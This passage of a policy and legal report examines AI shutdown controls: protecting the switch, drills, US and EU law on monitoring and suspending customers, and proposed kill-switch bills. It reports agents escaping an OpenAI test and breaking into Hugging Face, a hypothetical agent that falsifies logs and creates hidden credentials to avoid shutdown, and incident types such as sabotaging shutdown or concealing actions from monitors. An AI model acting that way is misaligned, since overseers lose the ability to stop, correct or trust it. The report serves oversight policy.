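Amazon rents out computing power and sells AI services, so it has a commercial interest in customers preferring engineering controls to compulsory shutdowns. Such controls are still useful, because an agent that can read only one database can do less harm before anyone stops it, and stopping it disrupts less of the company. But Garman's comparison includes an emergency brake, and a shutdown mechanism, like a brake, needs testing even if it is seldom used. Halting a model would also be more disruptive than stopping one car, because it could cut off everyone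 using the model.

### Protecting the switch from attackers

A system that can cut off thousands of customers would be valuable to criminals. TJ Marlin of the AI security company Guardrail Technologies told Computer Weekly (*US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*) that someone might steal the switch, hold it for ransom or forge an order to use it. He also objected that nobody had defined who would decide, how quickly, or what would happen if a false alarm took down something critical.

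Digital signatures make orders harder to forge, but someone who steals the signing key could still issue valid ones. Each order should name the exact system and action, and carry an expiry time and a single-use number so that nobody can reuse an old order.

Requiring several people to approve an order reduces this risk, and also makes it harder for one employee to abuse the switch. Suppose each of three officers has a 1% chance of being dishonest or having a stolen key, and a 90% chance of being reachable within 15 minutes. If these chances are independent, the results are:

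| Approval needed | Chance that a malicious order could pass | Chance of reaching enough officers in time |
|---|---|---|
| One designated officer | 1% | 90% |
| Any two of three officers | 0.03% | 97% |
| All three officers | 0.0001% | 73% |

Requiring two of the three officers is safer and quicker than relying on one. Requiring all three protects better against abuse, but would fail more than a quarter of the time in an emergency. The officers should use separate devices and communication channels, since one phishing campaign or network outage could otherwise affect all of them.

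Attackers may be able to provoke a shutdown order without issuing one themselves. A criminal with a hospital's stolen API key could send obviously malicious requests until the provider suspended the hospital. Signatures and joint approval would not help, because the order would be genuine. Before suspending the hospital, the provider could revoke only the stolen key and call a contact the hospital had registered in advance. It could also limit how many accounts its software may suspend in an hour without human approval. That would limit the harm from a faulty or manipulated detector, but it would slow the response to a real attack from many accounts.

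A rogue agent might instead prevent a shutdown by hiding the evidence that would justify it. Colgan and colleagues imagine an agent that a mid-sized company has adapted from a licensed model for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks, it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while sending the company falsified logs and creating credentials the company doesn't know about. They argue that such a system could cause several safeguards to fail together, so planners shouldn't treat those failures as independent. Though hypothetical, the scenario is a good reason to keep some monitoring and at least one means of shutdown outside the agent's reach.

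### Drills and restoration

In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, 79% said their organisation lacked a tested ability to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company sells security software and benefits from such findings, but OpenAI's slow shutdown in July shows that even a leading developer can have this problem.

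Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill that network operators could run. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including an account update that waits in a queue and a message to a supplier. Halfway through, the operator withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently that:

1. the queued actions stopped;
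2. the agent's credentials no longer work;
3. any tasks it had handed to other agents also ended;
4. the logs recorded what happened.

The independent check matters because a control panel can show that an agent has stopped while its queued actions continue. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* adds that organisations should run such drills with agents working together. Testing one agent at a time would have missed how OpenAI's agents cooperated in July. Drills should also include a false alarm and an officer who can't be reached.

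Organisations need to practise restoration as well as shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model among the possible responses. An earlier version may keep a service going, but it helps only if the fault is confined to the newer one. Before bringing the original system back, responders should replace exposed credentials and check the software against a trusted copy. They should then restore service to a few customers before the rest. Emergency orders should expire unless the approvers renew them, so that nobody has to remember to lift a mistaken one.

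Faster restoration also makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, suspending an innocent customer for an hour cost $1,000, and the provider needed a 1% probability that the account was involved in an attack before suspending it. If the customer had to wait two days for a successful appeal, the cost at the same hourly rate would be $48,000. With the same $100,000 of harm to avert, the required probability would rise to 32%.

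## Legal limits on monitoring customers and cutting them off

In the United States, a provider has wide freedom to monitor and shut down its own service, less freedom to share what it learns, and almost none to act on other people's computers. Many of the rules date from 1986, and courts have rarely applied them to AI.

### Reading customers' prompts

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 extended the Wiretap Act to messages travelling between computers. It also created the Stored Communications Act, which covers messages a provider holds.

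The Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept other people's communications without court approval, with some exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* explains that one party's consent is enough under federal law, although some states, including California, can require everyone's. An inference provider usually gets consent through its terms of service. It can also argue that it is a party to the conversation, because customers send their prompts to it. A cloud GPU provider is not a party when a customer's agent contacts a target, so it depends more on its contract with the customer.

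The other main exception lets a provider's staff intercept communications when this is necessary to run the service or protect the provider's own "rights or property". USENIX's *System Operator Privileges* gives the example of logging every keystroke typed by a suspected intruder. Under the U.S. Code (2023), companies that carry voice calls for the public may not monitor them at random except for mechanical or quality checks. That limit doesn't apply to providers of electronic communications.

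Courts have asked for a substantial connection between the monitoring and the threat to the provider. Many of their cases involved theft of telephone service, which harmed the phone company directly, whereas an AI-driven attack mainly harms someone other than the provider. The provider can argue that the attack also damages its service, but clear consent in the contract is a safer basis for monitoring.

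The Stored Communications Act puts few limits on a provider reading saved prompts, because its ban on unauthorised access exempts access that the provider authorises. Its limits on disclosing what the provider finds are much stricter.

### Telling other companies, victims or the police

The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* prohibits a provider that serves the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored communications, with some exceptions. These include disclosures made with the customer's consent or to protect the provider's own rights or property. In an emergency, the provider may disclose contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires it to do so without delay. An attack on a hospital's life-support equipment could qualify, but the theft of a customer list would not.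 Congress loosened this exception in 2002 by removing a requirement that the danger be immediate.

A provider may also give police contents that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to concern a crime, but a company whose classifier was searching for cyberattacks would have trouble arguing that it obtained them inadvertently.

The rules for account records, such as names and IP addresses, are looser. The Act restricts providers from giving these records to the government but not to other companies. In the earlier hospital supplier example, the model company could tell the cloud company which account was using the suspicious address at 03:05, but it would need an exception or a legal demand to tell the FBI. An exchange run by companies would therefore face fewer legal obstacles than one run by the government, though privacy policies and state laws could still restrict it.

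No exception specifically covers warning a victim. If the warning reveals what a customer wrote, the provider has to rely on consent, self-protection or the temporary 2015 information-sharing law.

### Whether the 1986 law covers prompts and agents

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and responses are both "contents" under the Stored Communications Act. She notes that courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than twenty years, and that search queries have counted as contents. The recipient doesn't need to be a person. Messages between an agent and its tools are probably also electronic communications, since the statutory definition includes transfers of data "of any nature".

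Government practice is consistent with this. In 2025, a federal agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant for OpenAI's records. Pfefferkorn warns against reading too much into this, because the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form. The application is also not a court ruling.

The Act's rule for remote computing services may be an obstacle. Under the U.S. Code, it protects contents that a provider holds solely for storage or processing and has no authority to access for other services. A company that reserves the right to use prompts for its own purposes might therefore fall outside this rule. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta in 2024, and the state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the case. If courts generally accepted the argument, companies that used more of their customers' data would face fewer limits on sharing it.

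*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes a new definition of processing services and a single rule requiring the government to get a warrant for contents. This would make the law clearer, but Congress would have to pass it.

### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't apply to a company that searches for its own reasons, but it does if the company acts as the government's instrument or agent.

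In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered federal rules that authorised railways to test employees for drugs and alcohol. The rules overrode conflicting state laws, barred employees from refusing the tests, and barred railways from agreeing to give them up in bargaining. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to the tests, but that the need for safety made them reasonable even without a warrant.

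By contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State of Wisconsin v. Andreas W. Rauch Sharak* (2026) that Google conducted a private search when its scanning software flagged four files as possible child sexual abuse material and an employee viewed them. Google had acted without police involvement and had a business reason to keep such material off its service. Federal law required it to report what it found, but expressly did not require it to search. A detective could then view the same files without a warrant, because the government may repeat a private search if it goes no further.

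A law requiring inference providers to scan every prompt for cyberattacks would be closer to *Skinner*. The government would have to show that the scanning was reasonable, and scanning millions of private conversations is harder to justify than testing train crews, as in *Skinner*. If the government failed to show this, a court could block the requirement or exclude the evidence from a criminal trial, though exclusion would not stop a provider from closing the attacker's account.

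A law would be easier to defend in court if it required providers to report attacks they found but left scanning voluntary. Park (2025) describes the child-abuse rules as "Mandatory Reporting, Not Mandatory Searching". The Stored Communications Act has an exception for child-abuse reports, and Congress would probably need to add one for reports of cyberattacks.

Police may also need a warrant to open files that a provider reported automatically. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported email attachments that no employee had opened, and an officer then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that he had gone further than Google's search and violated the Fourth Amendment. According to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit’s Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment*, two other federal appeals courts interpret the private search exception similarly,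 while two more let officers open such files without a warrant.

The courts that allow this have relied on the near certainty with which software can match a file to a known illegal image. A classifier's score for a prompt is much less certain, so the courts' reasoning may not extend to reports of cyberattacks. A provider can reduce the risk by having an employee read the flagged conversation, or by telling police that a suspicious record exists and waiting for a warrant. TechSpot's *ChatGPT conversations could end up in court* reports that OpenAI's staff can review conversations and contact police about an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Human review delays the report, but the provider can suspend the account in the meantime.

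### Warrants to identify an unknown attacker

When the government demands records, it usually has to consider whether the customer had a reasonable expectation of privacy in them. The Supreme Court has held that people generally lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as cheques written through a bank. It limited that rule on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding that obtaining two hours of phone location history from Google was a search.

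*Chatrie* concerned location data, but the majority compared that data to emails and documents, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. WilmerHale expects the reasoning to influence cases about other cloud data (*The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). This would favour privacy for prompts, which resemble documents more than bank records. As of early May, almost two months before *Chatrie*, the Congressional Research Service had found no federal ruling on chatbot histories (*Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026). Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* suggested that a user's privacy claim might be weaker when several agents and plug-ins handle the data.

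Police investigating an unknown attacker may want to find the account that sent a particular prompt. In September 2025, federal authorities obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user who had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. A prompt that unusual could point to one person, but a search for a common network-scanning request could identify thousands of innocent administrators. In *Chatrie*, investigators began with 19 devices and ended with the names of three users, but the Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the way they narrowed the search was constitutional.

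### Why victims may not break into an attacker's machine

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, bans intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and has no exception for self-defence. In its 2015 guidance, summarised in WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Best Practices Guidance on Cyber Incidents*, the Justice Department tells victims not to access or damage a system that appears to be attacking them, because doing so is probably illegal whatever the motive.

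The system an attack comes from may belong to another victim, which is one reason for caution. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from a machine used by a Modal customer. Wiping it could have destroyed that customer's work and the logs that later showed what the agents had done.

Defenders have much more freedom on their own networks. They may log traffic, block addresses, isolate machines, cancel credentials and set up decoys. The Justice Department says recording communications during an attack is typically lawful but advises companies to consult a lawyer. The Wiretap Act also allows government investigators to monitor an intruder on a victim's computer if the owner gives permission and certain other conditions are met.

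A decoy becomes legally riskier when it affects somebody else's machine. In Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, the lawyer John Carlin says that beacons, which can reveal where stolen data is, fall in a "grayer area", and that using one to cause damage looks more like hacking back. The same concern could apply to text that instructs an attacking agent to delete its own tools. The defender would only have put words on its own server, but the CFAA also bans knowingly sending a command and thereby intentionally causing unauthorised damage. How a court would treat such instructions is uncertain.

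In August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets companies act against foreign criminal groups under narrow conditions. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) requires them to work "under the control and oversight of the Federal Government". According to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), officials must approve every operation, and each company must post at least $1 million, which it could forfeit if it breaks its agreement. A company must stop if it unintentionally affects an American's system.

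The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised activity by law enforcement agencies, but it is unclear how far this exemption extends to a contractor. Cooley adds that companies could still face prosecution or lawsuits in the country where the target machine is located. ComplexDiscovery's *A program that does not exist yet* also finds the memorandum ambiguous about whether companies or government staff would carry out the operations. Officials had until 11 October 2026 to write the procedures, but they don't have to publish them. A victim that wants to strike back cannot use the programme without approval.

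### A company's own decision to suspend a customer

Due process limits the government, so a company that suspends a customer on its own initiative does not owe that customer a constitutional hearing. The contract matters much more. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend service when providing it would be illegal or would become materially more expensive, and which exclude liability for any resulting losses.

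A customer could still argue that the contract did not allow suspension for that reason or that the provider acted in bad faith. Courts in some states also refuse to enforce liability exclusions for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. A hospital patient harmed by the suspension never agreed to the provider's terms, but would have to show that the provider owed the patient a duty of care and caused the injury.

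Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act may provide another defence, because it protects services that voluntarily restrict access to objectionable material in good faith. It is less clear whether suspending an agent that sends harmful commands counts as restricting material. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit refused to extend section 230 immunity to a security company accused of blocking a rival's software for competitive reasons. A provider that keeps the evidence behind a suspension and offers a quick appeal could more easily show good faith.

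### When the government orders a shutdown

A government order needs a legal basis. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it. The order that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos and Fable in June 2026 relied on export controls, according to Mondaq. The export-control statute largely exempts such decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. A company challenging one might therefore have to rely on constitutional arguments or claim that the government exceeded its powers.

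Due process usually requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away property, but officials can sometimes act first in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld orders that immediately stopped dangerous mining. Operators could ask for temporary relief afterwards and get a decision within five days. An AI shutdown law could follow the same pattern, though five days might be too long for a hospital that had lost a critical service.

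The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but ordering a company to stop using its property may not count as a taking. During the Second World War, the government ordered non-essential gold mines to close so that miners would move to more urgent work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had not taken over or used the mines. A temporary order to stop running a model looks similar. A provider would have a stronger claim if officials seized its GPUs for government use.

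Customers would have an even harder time winning compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's output, preventing it from delivering steel that Omnia had agreed to buy. The Court held that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract but had not taken it. The government could make the same argument against a company that lost access to a halted model. These precedents come from other industries, so innocent customers could rely on compensation only if Congress wrote it into a shutdown law.

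### Privacy law in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to prompts that contain information about identifiable people, and covers American providers that offer services to people in the EU. To scan these prompts, a provider needs one of the legal bases in Article 6. The most likely is a legitimate interest, either the provider's own or a third party's. The scanning must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people affected must not outweigh it.

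Recital 49, an explanatory part of the GDPR, recognises network security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. A provider could therefore defend automatic scanning that keeps little data and sends only serious cases to staff. It would have a weaker case for letting employees read conversations at random. Scanning prompts about someone's health needs an additional legal basis under Article 9. If a business has hired the provider to process data only on the business's instructions, their contract must also allow the scanning.

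The EU's Court of Justice treats protecting a network differently from helping the police. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that a commercial company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with law enforcement to prevent or detect crime. The company would need a legal obligation to do so. Sharing lists of suspected attackers with other companies may fall under Article 10 of the GDPR, which restricts the processing of data about criminal offences.

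The ePrivacy Directive separately protects the confidentiality of communications by generally forbidding anyone except the users from intercepting or monitoring messages without the users' consent or specific legal authority. The rule covers network carriers and messaging services. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot when a person is only talking to a model, because the EU's definition of an interpersonal service requires an exchange between people. It might apply if an AI agent reads or sends messages within a conversation between people. In 2021, EU lawmakers had to pass a temporary exemption so that messaging services could keep scanning voluntarily for child abuse, but the exemption did not cover scanning for cyberattacks.

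Governments would struggle to require general scanning. The Digital Services Act bars them from placing hosting services and other intermediaries under a general duty to monitor. The Court of Justice held in *Schrems* (2015) that giving public authorities generalised access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy.

European customers also get some protection after a suspension. The GDPR restricts decisions made entirely by software when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and in many cases the person can ask for human review. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms must explain why. It must also inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear which of these hosting duties apply to an inference provider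 that only processes prompts.

The table gives the most likely authority for each action.

| Action | Who may take it | Authority in the US | Authority in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan prompts | The provider that handles them | Consent, or the Wiretap Act's exception for protecting the service | Legitimate interest under the GDPR, with extra conditions for sensitive data |
| Share an account identifier | The provider that holds it | With companies: the Stored Communications Act allows it. With government: consent, self-protection, an emergency or a legal demand | With companies: possibly a legitimate interest in network security. With police: a legal obligation |
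| Suspend an account | The provider | Contract, or a government order with a basis in law | Contract or a lawful order, with reasons or human review where the rules require them |
| Isolate a customer's machine | Its owner, a security company the owner has hired, or the cloud provider renting it out | Ownership, consent or contract | Ownership, consent or contract |
| Remove code from a stranger's machine | Police; possibly approved US companies under federal supervision | A Rule 41 warrant; the legal basis for company operations is untested | National police powers; EU law requires member states to criminalise serious unauthorised access |

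## Government mandates to build and use shutdown controls

No US federal law requires a provider to be able to shut down its own service, although the law allows it to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest AI companies to maintain the means to stop their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to stop the models. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the companies would carry out the orders themselves and that DHS would get no direct access to their servers.

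### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The text posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu covers technology developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such technology, or a system that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a programming interface or hosted service. A company and its affiliates must also together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

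The revenue test may not cover new models. A model that goes on sale in June 2027 will have earned nothing in 2026, so its coverage depends on whether "such technology" means that one model or all the company's AI products. DHS could settle this, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses and how developers make their weights available, so coverage could change considerably without another vote in Congress.

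### What companies would have to build and report

Within the same 90 days, DHS would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the technology down.

DHS would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, reducing its computing power or disabling one capability, though it would not have to require any of them. It would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Its voluntary technical standards for shutdown, which might help companies follow the binding rule, would be due after 180 days, three months later than the rule.

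The bill doesn't require companies to test these controls before an emergency. Officials would check compliance after an order, and by then a company might have discovered, as OpenAI did, that it didn't know where every copy was running.

Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If that period had started with OpenAI's alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Counted from the same alert, that deadline would have been 29 June, but the request has no legal force.

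### What counts as an incident

The bill defines four kinds of "covered incident":

1. An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

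Only the second kind requires actual harm. Read literally, the third could include a coding agent that hides a trivial mistake from its monitor. DHS could decline to issue an order then, but the company would still have to report it, so serious reports might arrive among many unimportant ones.

The definitions fit human-directed attacks less well. The operators of GTG-1002 intended Claude to break into companies, but Anthropic did not. Such an attack would arguably meet the second definition if it caused enough damage, because "a developer" did not intend the conduct. For smaller attacks, the company would need to be able to suspend an account that posed a risk of breaking the law, but DHS could not necessarily order the suspension.

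Incidents also have to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or misusing a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it. The bill could still apply because it defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still under way. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to tests that affect nobody outside the company.

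### Orders, appeals and penalties

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The Secretary would first have to determine that an incident "has occurred". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a broader power over models the government considers too dangerous, but under the bill's text, the Secretary could not issue an order without an incident, even if a model was dangerous.

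The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials could verify compliance through audits or inspections, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so this stage could take a week. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Only the company would have these rights, so a hospital that depended on the model could not appeal under the bill. Orders would not expire automatically.

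Under the text, the maximum penalty for violating the emergency-order provisions is $20 million for each day of violation, though some press accounts describe it as a per-violation penalty. For other violations, the maximum is $2 million a day. DHS could impose either penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to take good-faith efforts into account. A company that spent ten days finding the last copy of a model could in theory owe $200 million if DHS treated every day as a violation. Minor violations and technical defects would carry no penalty if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovery.

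### How far the bill reaches in the three hosting cases

| Where the model runs | Who could stop it | Would H.R. 9917 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Closed model, developer's service | The developer | Yes, if both thresholds are met |
| (b) Open-weight model, inference provider | The inference provider | Only if the model cost enough to develop and the provider earned $500 million from it |
| (b) Open-weight model, rented GPUs | The cloud GPU provider | Probably not, because it rents out hardware and does not offer the model |
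| (c) Private machines | The attacker | No |
| (c) Hijacked machines, and the attack's targets | The machine's owner | No, unless the owner separately qualifies as a large AI company |

The bill can cover inference providers that don't develop models, so it reaches slightly beyond the large developers. But many hosts of open-weight models will fall below the revenue threshold, and some models may fall below the cost threshold. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million in GPU rental. That figure excludes earlier experiments, and newer models may cost far more, but a model can evidently be useful to an attacker without costing $100 million.

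A large cloud company might be covered when it sells access to a model but not when it rents a customer the GPUs to run the same model. The DHS order would then stop the model access but not the GPU rental. A developer that published its model's weights and ran no service would not be covered.

Lieu presents the bill mainly as a response to closed-weight models. In CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he says the bill is urgent because advanced closed-weight models are already hacking other companies.

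### The June 2026 order against Mythos and Fable

The government has already taken models offline without a shutdown law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign users' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate those users from everyone else, so it disabled both models for all customers. An email address and a payment card don't establish a user's nationality, and employees in many countries may use the same business account.

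Fable, at least, was apparently available again by mid-July, when Hugging Face tried to use it to investigate the intrusion, so its suspension lasted at most about six and a half weeks.

In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors say the models' hacking capabilities led Commerce to use an export law "awkwardly". The law was a poor fit because export controls regulate who may receive a technology, whereas a response to a cyberattack should usually depend on what an account or agent is doing. A provider ordered to block foreigners cannot keep low-risk foreign customers connected or limit the restriction to the model's hacking abilities.

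The sponsors also say their bill would address the problems behind the June order, including models with "insufficient guardrails". The bill's text doesn't support this claim, because a model can have dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards without causing any of the four kinds of incident. Before such an incident, DHS could not issue an emergency order, and the government might turn to export controls again.

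### Competing proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by its developer. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that one senator can block. Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The Senate did not vote on the substance of the bill, so little can be inferred about how many senators support the idea.

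The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill sponsored by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, covers the networks where agents operate. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported it on 3 September. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and runs it, monitoring it, and revoking its access. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) says federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents. For other companies, the standards would be guidance.

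This could make it quicker to isolate an unauthorised agent inside a government network, wherever its model runs, but it would not stop the agent from attacking somebody else. Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in the standards. Infoblox, for example, praises the bill for building agent discovery on the domain name system, which is central to its products.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is closer to the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Internal use would include experiments such as OpenAI's, and Commerce could act before anyone was harmed. The power therefore fits both incidents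 that Lieu cites better, though officials would have to predict a catastrophe rather than confirm an event.

Two other proposals would regulate the development and release of models. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each one, with a possible 30-day extension, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause nobody could train or fine-tune covered models or deploy unreleased ones. The pause alone would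 not stop an attacker from running a model that was already public.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Main control | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | DHS orders to large AI companies | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A switch controlled by the developer | Fast-track attempt blocked on 16 September |
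| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for agents on an organisation's own systems | Still a proposal on 18 November |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Commerce orders to frontier developers | Trahan was revising it in late November |
| American AI Security Act | Government review before release | In two House committees after its introduction on 10 November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | A development pause and a permanent ban | In committee in both chambers |

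Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers, with 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto them. National Law Review expects the filibuster to favour bipartisan proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, but notes that the administration has opposed binding safety mandates.

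Trahan may advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. One disagreement is over whether states can add their own requirements on audits and incident reports. The original bill would have blocked them from doing so, while Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Lieu also opposes treating federal rules as a maximum.

### Voluntary commitments and California

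The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is also voluntary, so it gives officials no power to fine a company that fails to stop a model.

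California's governor has issued an executive order on emergency shutoffs. Such an order can direct state agencies and influence what they buy, but a governor generally needs legislation to impose a new duty on private companies.

California's legislature passed such a bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to cut off training or inference by any customer renting enough computing power to train such a model, which would not have covered an attacker who rented a single server. The cluster provision is still a precedent for covering the cloud companies that H.R. 9917 leaves out, and Wiener enters Congress in January 2027.

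### European and British powers

The EU's AI Act already gives a regulator some power to take a general-purpose model off the market. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice suggests reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five, compared with 15 days in H.R. 9917.

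Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and request that its provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't have to wait for deaths or $100 million in damage before using these powers. But the procedure is designed for supervising products and may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider, so it is poorly suited to a three-hour intrusion.

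The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Once those rules apply, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. That duty doesn't help against an attacker who wants to keep the system running.

The EU's powers are also weaker outside case (a). Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a provider from the systemic-risk duties, but a recall cannot delete copies that others have downloaded. A company that only hosts someone else's model is generally not its provider, and a company that rents out GPUs is even further from being one. The Act also excludes research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is debatable whether an experiment that escapes onto the internet becomes such a test.

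In Britain, amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposed powers to shut down data centres. The government rejected the version from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. The bill as introduced in November 2025 already brought large data centres under cyber regulation and let ministers direct regulated organisations on national security grounds. An explicit shutdown power would make it clearer whether such a direction could include switching off a customer's machines.

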